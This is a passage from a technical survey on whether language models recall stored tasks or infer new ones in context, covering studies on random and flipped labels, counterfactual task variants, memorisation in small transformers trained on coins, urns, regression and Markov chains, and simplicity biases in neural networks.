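Wang and colleagues also found that late memorisation affects how networks use categories of symbols, not only how they rank strings. In a second artificial language, symbols of category M were always followed by symbols of category N. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the M symbols to make an artificial symbol that no training string contained. Early in training, networks predicted an N after it. Late in training, the largest network gave N symbols very little probability after the artificial symbol, although it still tended to predict them after real M symbols, even in pairs it had not seen. The category information it had learned had apparently become tied to the individual symbols.

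Both studies used small networks, and Wang and colleagues repeated the training data many times. A large language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times has much less opportunity to reach the late stage, except on passages that recur.

### Tasks that the context only selects

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), gave the first detailed theory in which a prompt selects a stored task. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as its topic and format, which determines how the text continues. To predict the next token, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The worked examples in a prompt also share a concept, the task, and the model infers it in the same way. Its prediction is then a Bayesian mixture with concepts as the sources.

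Xie and colleagues addressed the problem that prompts don't look like training documents. A list of unrelated sentences with labels is an unlikely piece of text under any concept, and the abrupt jumps between examples may favour the wrong one. They proved that the model still settles on the right concept if each example provides more evidence for it than the jumps provide against it. Suppose that an example adds 2 bits of evidence on average and a jump removes half a bit. After ten examples, the evidence favours the right concept over its rival by 15 bits, which multiplies its odds by about 33,000.

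Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents generated in this way. Both predicted better when the prompt contained more examples, but the transformers failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. The theory thus explains how a model finds a task it has already learned, while success on a new task would have to come from other mechanisms.

If the examples in a prompt only identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. A film review full of praise might be labelled "negative". They tested twelve models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and accuracy typically fell by no more than about five percentage points. Accuracy depended more on whether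 the prompt showed the right set of possible labels, the right kind of text and the right format. Random labels can't teach a model which reviews count as positive, so the models must have already known this.

Later work limited this conclusion. Random labels are uninformative, but they don't consistently contradict what a model has learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead, calling every positive review in the prompt negative. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning. The largest models followed the reversed labels so often that their accuracy, scored against the usual meaning, fell below chance. They could also learn labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar".

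In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues used random labels to test whether a model recognises a familiar task, and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols to test whether it can learn a mapping from the examples. Even small models could recognise tasks, and adding parameters or examples helped little. Only larger models could learn the mapping, and they did so better with more examples.

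Accuracy may also have understated how much labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that the models' probabilities almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. Random labels can make a model much less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. The models also had difficulty completely overriding a label's usual meaning, however many examples with reversed labels they were given.

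These results favour a mixed account over pure retrieval. Even so, a model that follows reversed labels may be retrieving its stored knowledge of which reviews are positive and learning from the prompt only that the labels are swapped. Similarly, with Yin and Steinhardt's antonym prompts, the model infers the task from the context and recalls the answer from its weights. The clearest counterexamples to pure retrieval come from small transformers, which can handle new tasks if they trained on enough different ones.

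### Familiar rules in unfamiliar forms

If a model has stored a task only in its usual form, it should do worse when the form changes, even if the underlying rule stays the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven pairs of tasks to test this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, 35 + 47 is 83, because 5 + 7 makes twelve, which is one nine and three. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same as in base 10.

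The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, when it reasoned step by step.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues checked whether the model had understood each instruction by asking an easier question about the same conditions. When asked for the number that follows a given one in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the base explains only part of its errors.

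Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy, but this fell to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It still correctly answered every question about where the swapped pieces stood. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python, but only 24.8% in a version that numbers list items from one instead of zero. On logic problems, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

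The differences in GPT-4's accuracy between bases also bear on whether it prefers short programs. A program that adds in base 8 and one that adds in base 9 differ in a single constant, so a prior based on program length would give them nearly equal weight. But GPT-4 did much better in base 8, which is more common in writing about computers, than in base 9. One could choose a universal machine with a shorter code for base 8, but that choice would be based on how often base 8 occurs in the training text.

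Such a drop shows that performance depends on familiarity, but not that the model lacks the rule. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, and 16 worked examples cover very few of them. Those examples still raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, so GPT-4 must have combined them with a more general procedure for addition. Wu and colleagues stress that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They found that better results on the familiar version of a task usually went with better results on the unfamiliar one, both across models and across problems.

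The unfamiliar version may also be harder in itself. To find a note of a well-known melody in a different key, a musician may first recall the note in the usual key and then take the extra step of shifting it. But the tests could also underestimate how much the models rely on familiarity, because some of the unfamiliar versions surely occur in the training text.

One of the paper's arguments for memorisation is weaker than it looks. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which Wu and colleagues attribute to memory. But a model that used the same procedure in every base and made more errors per digit in base 9 would show the same difference. If errors were independent, the 38.6% accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 would imply 14.9% on four-digit sums, and the measured figure was 14.6%. In base 10 the same calculation gives 96%, but accuracy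 fell to 83.4%, so even there GPT-4 was not simply looking answers up.

### Recent models on altered tasks

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer tests have used different tasks. The most carefully matched is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. The researchers wrote twelve questions for each text and then replaced its names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept the text coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. Each question had ten invented versions that needed the same reasoning.

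They tested nine models, the strongest being Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, every model did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors. The drop is small beside those of GPT-4 in 2023, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The open model OLMo 3 was much more accurate when trained to reason at length, but its accuracy also dropped more on the invented versions.

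Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real answer, so few of the errors seem to come from models ignoring the invented text and answering from memory. Another possibility is that the invented names did not trigger recall of the stored answer, which helps the models with real texts. That should also have lowered accuracy on questions whose answer was the same in both versions, but only three of the nine models showed a clear loss there. Neither recall explanation fits both results well, though the two groups contained different questions and may have differed in difficulty. Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

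Accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were replaced. A half-altered text still mentions familiar people and places but contains false claims about them, and the models' prior knowledge apparently made such a text harder for them to process than a wholly invented one.

Images can produce much larger failures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models had to count the pieces in pictures of chess boards whose starting position had been altered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were right less than 10% of the time, while three models that reason before answering all scored above 26%. The models were also bad at counting the rows and columns of game boards, so poor visual perception may explain part of what looks like reliance on memory.

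The largest gap among recent tests comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 problems in Python and in five languages invented as puzzles or jokes. One was Brainfuck, on which Grau-Moya and colleagues based the language they used. Another, Whitespace, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all the problems in Python. In the unusual languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of interpreter feedback, and none solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

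Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to how rare these languages are in training data. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. But the designers of these languages also made them hard to use on purpose. An experienced programmer with the documentation would find the problems much harder in Brainfuck than in Python, so the languages differ in difficulty as well as familiarity.

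A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported very different results for coding agents, which can write and run programs as they work. Given 80 problems in each of four of these languages, an agent based on GPT-5.4 solved all 80 in Whitespace, Shakespeare and Befunge-98, and 79 in Brainfuck. In Sharma and Chopra's tests, the same model at the same reasoning setting had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language. Smaller models did well only in Whitespace. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 65 problems in Whitespace but at most six in each of the other three languages.

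So the low scores on EsoLang-Bench did not mean that GPT-5.4 lacked the algorithms or could not apply them in an unfamiliar language. Metaprogramming, or writing programs that write other programs, lets an agent do much of the work in a language it knows well. This is compatible with memorised tasks, because the agent can retrieve a familiar algorithm and then build a translator for the unfamiliar language. But it has to work out the translator from the documentation and the results of running its code.

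## When small transformers recall training tasks and when they infer new ones

Nobody can list the tasks a large language model has stored, so tests on such models rarely show whether a model is recalling a task or inferring it. With small transformers, researchers can choose the training tasks, count them, and calculate exactly how a predictor limited to those tasks would respond to a new one.

### Two predictors and a new coin

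Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare trained transformers with two Bayesian mixtures. Suppose researchers draw D tasks, w₁ to w_D, from a wider distribution and train a network on sequences from those tasks alone. D is the task diversity. The memorising predictor averages over the D training tasks:

M(next | past) = Σ_d P(w_d | past) P(next | w_d, past).

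The generalising predictor averages over every task that the wider distribution could have produced:

G(next | past) = ∫ P(w | past) P(next | w, past) dw.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, as in any Bayesian mixture.

Take again two training coins, used equally often, that land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A new coin shows 7 heads in 10 tosses. The 0.9 coin gives these tosses a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, and the 0.1 coin gives them 0.1⁷ × 0.9³. The odds in favour of the 0.9 coin are therefore 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and the memorising predictor's probability of another head is

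(6,561 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 6,562 ≈ 0.90.

If the wider distribution makes every bias θ equally likely, the generalising predictor gives

∫ θ · θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

The generalising predictor also has a lower log loss on these ten tosses, 10.4 bits against 12.0. If the new coin lands heads 70% of the time, the memorising predictor will keep losing about 0.22 bits more per toss than a predictor that uses the true bias, however long the sequence. But training measures a network's loss only on the training coins. On ten tosses with 9 heads, which is typical of the 0.9 coin, the memorising predictor loses 5.7 bits and the generalising one 6.8. Training on log loss therefore favours memorising, which raises the question of why a transformer would ever generalise.

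The two predictors become harder to tell apart as the number of training tasks grows. With nine training coins, biased 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the memorising predictor also gives another head a probability of 0.67 after 7 heads in 10 tosses.

### Early findings, from 2022 to 2024

Wurgaft and colleagues build on earlier experiments that each found part of the pattern. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied a classification task in which the context lists items with their labels and the network must label one more item. They found that the statistical properties of the training data affect whether a transformer learns to use the context to do this. To test in-weights learning separately, they kept the item to be labelled out of the context, so copying a label from there could not help.

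Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a vector w, and the network saw inputs x with outputs y = w·x plus noise. For this problem, the memorising predictor estimates w by averaging the training vectors, with more weight on those that fit the examples well. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard formula that needs no stored vectors:

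ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Below a critical number of training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. Above it, they behaved like ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues called this "non-Bayesian" because the best Bayesian predictor for the training data is the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior over all regression tasks. Both sides accept the measurements but disagree about which prior to use as the standard.

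Transformers can also lose the ability to handle new tasks. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on classification for much longer. The networks first learned to copy labels from the context with an induction head, but later lost this ability and relied on labels stored in their weights.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found both effects in transformers trained on Markov chains (*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*). The transformers used four strategies, depending on the number of training chains and the length of training.

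| Strategy | What it measures in the context | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | How often each symbol occurs | Those frequencies |
| Transition counting | How often each symbol follows each other symbol | Those frequencies |
| Frequency-based recall | How often each symbol occurs, to identify the training chain | The chain's stored transition probabilities |
| Transition-based recall | How often each symbol follows each other symbol, to identify the training chain | The chain's stored transition probabilities |

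Suppose one training chain usually repeats its last symbol and another usually switches, but both produce as many zeros as ones. A transformer can distinguish these chains after a few symbols if it recalls them by their transitions, but not if it recalls them by their symbol frequencies.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for a single explanation of the diversity threshold and the later fading. They trained small transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks:

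- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of, say, eight kinds of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. This extends the coin example, and the generalising predictor again adds one to the count of each kind.
- **Linear regression.** This is the problem that Raventós and colleagues studied.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The context shows noisy versions of several items with their labels, followed by another noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor compares this last item with the stored training items and ignores the context. The generalising predictor compares it with the items in the context and copies the labels of the closest ones.

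To place a network h between the two predictors, they measured how far its predictions were from those of each and calculated the relative distance:

d_rel = ½ [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. For example, if the generalising predictor gave the new coin a 0.67 probability of heads, the memorising predictor gave 0.90 and the network gave 0.72, the network's relative distance would be about 0.23.

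In all three settings, the networks memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. For numbers in between, they generalised first and memorised later. The transformer in the urn setting had only one layer, so it could not contain a two-layer induction head. The fading that Singh and colleagues saw therefore cannot be peculiar to induction heads.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern by treating training itself as Bayesian inference with two hypotheses, M and G. The network's prediction is then a weighted average of what the two predictors output. The weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

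η = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the number of training steps, L_G and L_M are the predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. The loss term is the evidence from training, which increasingly favours M because M has the lower loss. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to N, but a network learns less from each further step, and α describes this slowdown. The complexity term penalises M because it has to store every training task. K_M therefore grows with D, while G is the same short procedure for any number of tasks.

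Early in training, the penalty on memorising outweighs the evidence for it, so the network generalises. If training lasts long enough, this reverses and the network memorises. With many tasks, the penalty is so large that an ordinary training run ends before the reversal, which looks like a threshold in task diversity.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated K_G and K_M by compressing the Python code for each predictor, with any table of tasks it needs, and taking the size of the smallest file. For each network size, context length and task dimension, they fitted the three remaining free parameters, α, β and γ, on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and kept the rest for testing. Over 72 such sets of experiments, the formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation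 of 0.97 for urns and 92% agreement for classification. The calculated weight on M correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or higher in every setting.

The formula also implies when memorisation should take over, namely when η reaches zero:

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks makes M more complex and brings its loss closer to G's, and both changes increase the fraction. If α were one half, doubling the fraction would quadruple N*. The time to memorisation should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and without limit as the two losses converge. The researchers tested this with urns, training for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and for 10 million with 512. The times grew faster than the number of tasks, but the last two transitions departed from the predicted curve because memorisation had slowed.

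The formula explains much of the behaviour with three fitted numbers, although some of its success depends on other choices. It does not cover the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. In classification with 16-dimensional items, it gave too little weight to memorising when there were few tasks, so the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. Without the exponent β, the penalty on complexity was much too strong. Wider feedforward layers led to more memorisation, which the formula could match only with a smaller β. The experiments are good evidence for some trade-off between loss and complexity, but weaker evidence that the size of compressed Python code measures what is simple for a transformer.

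Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept moving towards the memorising predictor, although the network was getting closer to both predictors. The measure also divides by the distance between the two predictors, which is small when there are many tasks, so a slight change in the network's predictions can look like a clear move towards one of them.

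### The prior behind the predictions

Comparing predictions can also fail to distinguish predictors with very different priors. Before the first toss, the two-coin prior and the uniform prior both give heads a probability of one half. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tell such priors apart by having the network generate many long sequences. For each sequence, they repeatedly sample a symbol from the network's prediction and feed it back as input, then calculate the share of heads. A network with the two-coin prior would produce shares near 0.9 or 0.1, while one with the uniform prior would produce shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each sequence begins with the same prompt, the shares are samples from the network's posterior after that prompt.

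A transformer trained on coins of every bias passed this test. With no prompt, its shares were close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they closely followed the exact posterior, a Beta(6, 28) distribution with a mean of 0.18.

Aswadi and colleagues then tested transformers trained on limited numbers of urns, regression tasks or Markov chains. As the number of tasks grew, the networks' posteriors moved from the memorising predictor to the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they moved to the generalising predictor and later back to the memorising one. For urns, this method revealed a threshold that did not show in the predictions alone after prompts of 16 draws.

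The exception was a transformer trained on eight regression tasks, which matched neither predictor's posterior when given examples from a new task. It may have been computing something else, or the method may have failed. The method is valid for urns and regression only if the order of the examples eventually stops affecting the network's probabilities, which nobody has shown for trained transformers.

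### The circuits behind the four strategies

Looking inside the network gives separate evidence about which strategy it uses. Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy when they repeated the Markov chain experiment with ten symbols and a two-layer transformer. Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block that processes each position separately.

For frequency counting, the first attention block averages almost evenly over the whole sequence, and a feedforward block turns the average into a prediction. The current symbol has almost no effect on this prediction. Frequency-based recall begins with the same average, but the feedforward blocks combine it with the current symbol to retrieve stored transition probabilities. Transition counting uses an induction head that averages over all earlier matches.

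The circuit for transition-based recall was new. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector. The second attention block averages these vectors over the sequence, instead of looking for matches, to produce a task vector that identifies the chain. The last feedforward block combines the task vector with the current symbol and outputs the stored probabilities for the next symbol. This works only if the encoding of pairs is non-linear. If each pair's vector were just the sum of one vector for each of its symbols, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurred, not on which symbol followed which.

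To check this interpretation, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Further tests suggested that the vector encodes how likely each training chain is, not the transition frequencies in the context. This is close to a literal implementation of the memorising predictor, which weighs the stored tasks and then predicts with them.

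However, the same type of circuit can generalise. The researchers built a simplified network that could only encode pairs, average them and decode the result. With enough training chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition between ten symbols, the network predicted new chains almost as well as possible. Inferring a new chain therefore does not require an induction head, and finding a task vector in a network does not prove that the network is recalling a stored task.

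### A lower and an upper threshold

All the networks began by counting frequencies. What they did next depended on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | Strategies in order |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Frequency counting, frequency-based recall, transition-based recall |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequency counting, transition counting, transition-based recall |
| More than about 7,000 | Frequency counting, transition counting |

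In the middle range, the network learns to predict new chains and later loses this ability. Recall replaces counting because it needs less context. Identifying one of 64 chains takes only six bits of evidence, while counting requires estimating up to 90 independent transition probabilities from the sequence.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between circuits during training. They describe the network's prediction as a weighted average of the outputs of two circuits. Training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better, which makes that circuit's updates larger and the other's smaller. The circuit that predicts better early on can therefore come to dominate, even if the other would have become the better predictor with more training. Induction heads form after about the same number of steps for any number of chains, but memorising takes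 longer with more chains. The lower threshold is the number of chains at which the two take equally long.

The researchers also explained when induction heads form. In a stripped-down transformer, they showed that weak regularities in the data push the network towards this circuit from the start. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol before the current one, which slightly favours attending to the previous position. Because the push is weak, the loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. The theory predicts that this delay grows with sequence length n roughly as n/log n when the network predicts only the last symbol. Tests with simple gradient descent agreed, but results with more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings did not follow the theory as closely.

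Several results support the competition account. When the researchers trained 64 networks from different random starts on 94 chains, each network either formed an induction head early or did not form one within 50,000 steps. Slowing only the updates that build the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, although the architecture stayed the same. This should not have happened if the threshold depended only on how many chains the network could store. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the last feedforward block the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold.

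The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In the middle range, the time between the appearance of transition counting and the return to recall grows with the number of chains K roughly as

(7,000 − K)^(−2).

By this rule alone, the generalising phase would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no experiment can run long enough to show that a network will never memorise. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that networks had memorised gave about 5,000.

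The simplified network's capacity, the number of chains it could recall, grew about exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the block that turns the task vector into probabilities cut capacity tenfold, while changing the block that encodes the pairs made little difference. Retrieving the right probabilities for a chain was apparently harder than identifying the chain. Gibson and colleagues consider the capacity explanation likely but unproven.

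These findings only partly agree with the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. The formula sets no upper limit on the number of tasks a network will eventually memorise, as long as memorising them lowers the training loss. With several thousand chains, both accounts predict generalisation throughout any practical training run, and neither study could observe what would happen after that. The accounts differ more clearly near the lower threshold. The formula assigns the same weight to memorising for all networks with the same size, data and training time, but in the experiments with 94 chains, which strategy a network ended up using depended on its random start. A complete account would need to include both the trade-off between loss and complexity and the speed at which circuits form.

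### Tests with known posteriors

The experiments so far used a limited number of training tasks, which made recall possible. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) instead generated a new task for every sequence, using tasks whose exact posterior is known.

In one, the network had to learn a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, far too many to store. After k − 1 pairs, the exact answer for a new input gives equal probability to the 21 − k outputs that have not yet appeared. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is

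log₂(21 − k) bits.

This value falls from 4.32 bits for the first pair to 1 bit for the nineteenth. The researchers compared it with the entropy of the network's prediction at every position.

Another task used hidden Markov models, in which a source moves between hidden states and prints a symbol that depends on its current state. The network received the probabilities for a new source at the start of each sequence and had to keep track of the likely state. The exact method carries the probabilities of the states one step forward and then reweights them by how well each state explains the new symbol:

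P(state s now) ∝ P(symbol | s) Σ_r P(s | r) P(state r before).

Another task was associative recall, in which the network reads a list of pairs and then must name the partner of one item. The table compares transformers with three other kinds of network. Mamba, like an LSTM, keeps a memory of fixed size, but it controls more flexibly how each input changes that memory. The feedforward network received the whole context at once and had neither attention nor memory.

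| Network | Mappings: average entropy error | Hidden Markov models: average entropy error | Associative recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance |

Two distributions can have the same entropy but different probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformers' full distributions with the exact ones. On new inputs in the mapping task, the two differed by 2.7% of the total probability. On a regression task with a continuous range of answers, the transformer was less accurate, but its prediction was still about six times closer to the Bayesian one than the feedforward network's was.

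Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian prediction requires up to three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about a changing state, and retrieving items by their content. They think transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two but struggles with retrieval, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence. The LSTM's failures are large enough to support at least part of this, for the training methods used. Mamba's lead over the transformer on hidden Markov models is much less informative, because differences in tuning can matter far more than the gap between the two models. Another transformer of almost the same size, optimised for that task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table.

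The optimised transformer, trained on sequences of 20 symbols, also worked on longer ones, with an average error of only 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. A transformer with attention disabled in its top two layers did almost as well at the training length, but its error rose to 1.79 bits on the longer sequences.

These experiments rule out recall of individual mappings and sources, but not recall of a procedure. All the mapping sequences have the same structure, so a network can store the rule "spread the probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared". This rule gives the exact Bayesian answer without considering any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings separately. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which evidence can be processed step by step, and say they have not shown general Bayesian model selection.

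### Why a match with these predictors says little about programs

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a narrow family of sources, such as coins, urns, straight-line relationships, Markov chains or mappings. Even the generalising predictor considers nothing outside its family. Suppose the ten tosses with 7 heads came in this order, with 1 for heads:

1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1

The generalising predictor ignores order, so it gives a probability of 0.67 that the next symbol is 1, as before. A short program that repeats 110 also predicts a 1. If a 1 comes, the program predicts a 0 next, while the generalising predictor raises its probability of another 1 to 9/13, or 0.69. A mixture over all programs would also give weight to the repeating program.

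Random coins seldom produce strings like this, so such strings hardly affect the average match between a network and the coin predictor. On ordinary tosses, a mixture over programs would also come to predict much as the coin predictor does, because a short program can compute the coin predictor's probabilities. A network that only counts heads and one that weighs every program should therefore both match the coin predictor closely on coin tosses. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the network on strings like the repeating one, but training only on coins would not prepare a network to predict a pattern there.

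## Whether transformers prefer simple explanations, and simple by what measure

Training a network only on coin tosses does not teach it to favour the short program that repeats 110. If transformers trained on richer data do favour short programs, the preference could come from the way weights map to functions, from gradient descent, or from what the network has learned to do with its context. Researchers have measured such preferences in both the weights and the context, but with several measures of simplicity.

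### Random weights and simple functions

A single artificial neuron can show why random weights favour some functions. A neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron gives the same output for every input 55% of the time, although only two of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs are constant. Many settings produce a constant because b only has to outweigh the other two numbers. The function AND comes up 1.5% of the time, because b must be negative enough to cancel either weight alone but not both together.

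Even here, the preference does not quite match program length. OR comes up 4.2% of the time, almost three times as often as AND, although their programs are equally long in any ordinary language. If we wrote the inputs as −1 and 1, the two would be equally likely. Exclusive or, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, never comes up because a single unit cannot compute it.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, gave a general bound on how probable a complex output can be. If random inputs go into a fixed map, the probability of an output x satisfies

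P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The reason is that a probable output has a short code. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probabilities and then specify x in about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so

K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(map) + c.

An output with a probability of 1/1,000 can be described in about ten bits plus a description of the map. For a neural network, the map goes from weights to functions, and its description includes the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. If this description is short, no very complex function can have a high probability.

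The bound limits the probability of complex functions but does not guarantee that simple ones are common. A map that copies n random bits to its output has a very short description and satisfies the bound, yet it gives every n-bit string the same probability. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks differ from this map.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave small networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Some functions came up again and again, and these were simple. With seven binary inputs, a function is a table of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ such tables, so repeats would be extremely unlikely if every function were equally probable. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that this preference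 for simple functions is strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex ones. They also weakened the preference by starting with larger random weights, and the resulting networks generalised worse on simple targets. The preference therefore depends on a network's initial weights as well as its architecture.

These studies estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new substrings that appear as the table of outputs is read in order. Repetitive tables score low, but a table with little repetition can score high even if a short program generates it. The results are therefore more direct evidence of a preference for functions with repetitive outputs than of a preference for short programs.

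Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reported in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that language models also tend to generate low-complexity sequences, after training and even with random weights. One likely reason for the tendency before training is that the network maps similar contexts to similar probabilities, which makes repetition likely. This would favour 010101… but not the growing runs.

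### Bayesian learning over weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect networks with Solomonoff induction by analysing an idealised form of training. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weights in a large box and updates it by Bayes' rule after each labelled example. SLT is singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning when many parameter settings can give the same function, and AIT is algorithmic information theory.

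Suppose that every program is a string of exactly T bits and that all such strings are equally likely. If a predictor needs only C bits, the machine never uses the remaining T − C, which *From SLT to AIT* calls "garbage bits", so they can take any values. At least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T strings then implement the predictor, which gives it a prior probability of at least 2^(−C). Short programs therefore get more weight, even though all strings are equally likely.

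Weights that a network does not need could play the same role as the unused bits. Bushnaq proves that for any setting of the weights w*, any tolerance ε and any sequence of N inputs, the learner's expected total loss is at most

C(w*, ε) + Nε + (expected total loss of the network with weights w*).

C(w*, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box where the network's log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. If 50 weights must each stay within a particular thousandth of their range and the others can take any value, C(w*, ε) is 50 × log₂ 1,000, or about 498 bits, however many other weights there are. If ε is 0.001 bits, 100,000 examples add at most another 100 bits. The inputs need not come from a fixed distribution, which is an advantage over the usual theorems of singular learning theory.

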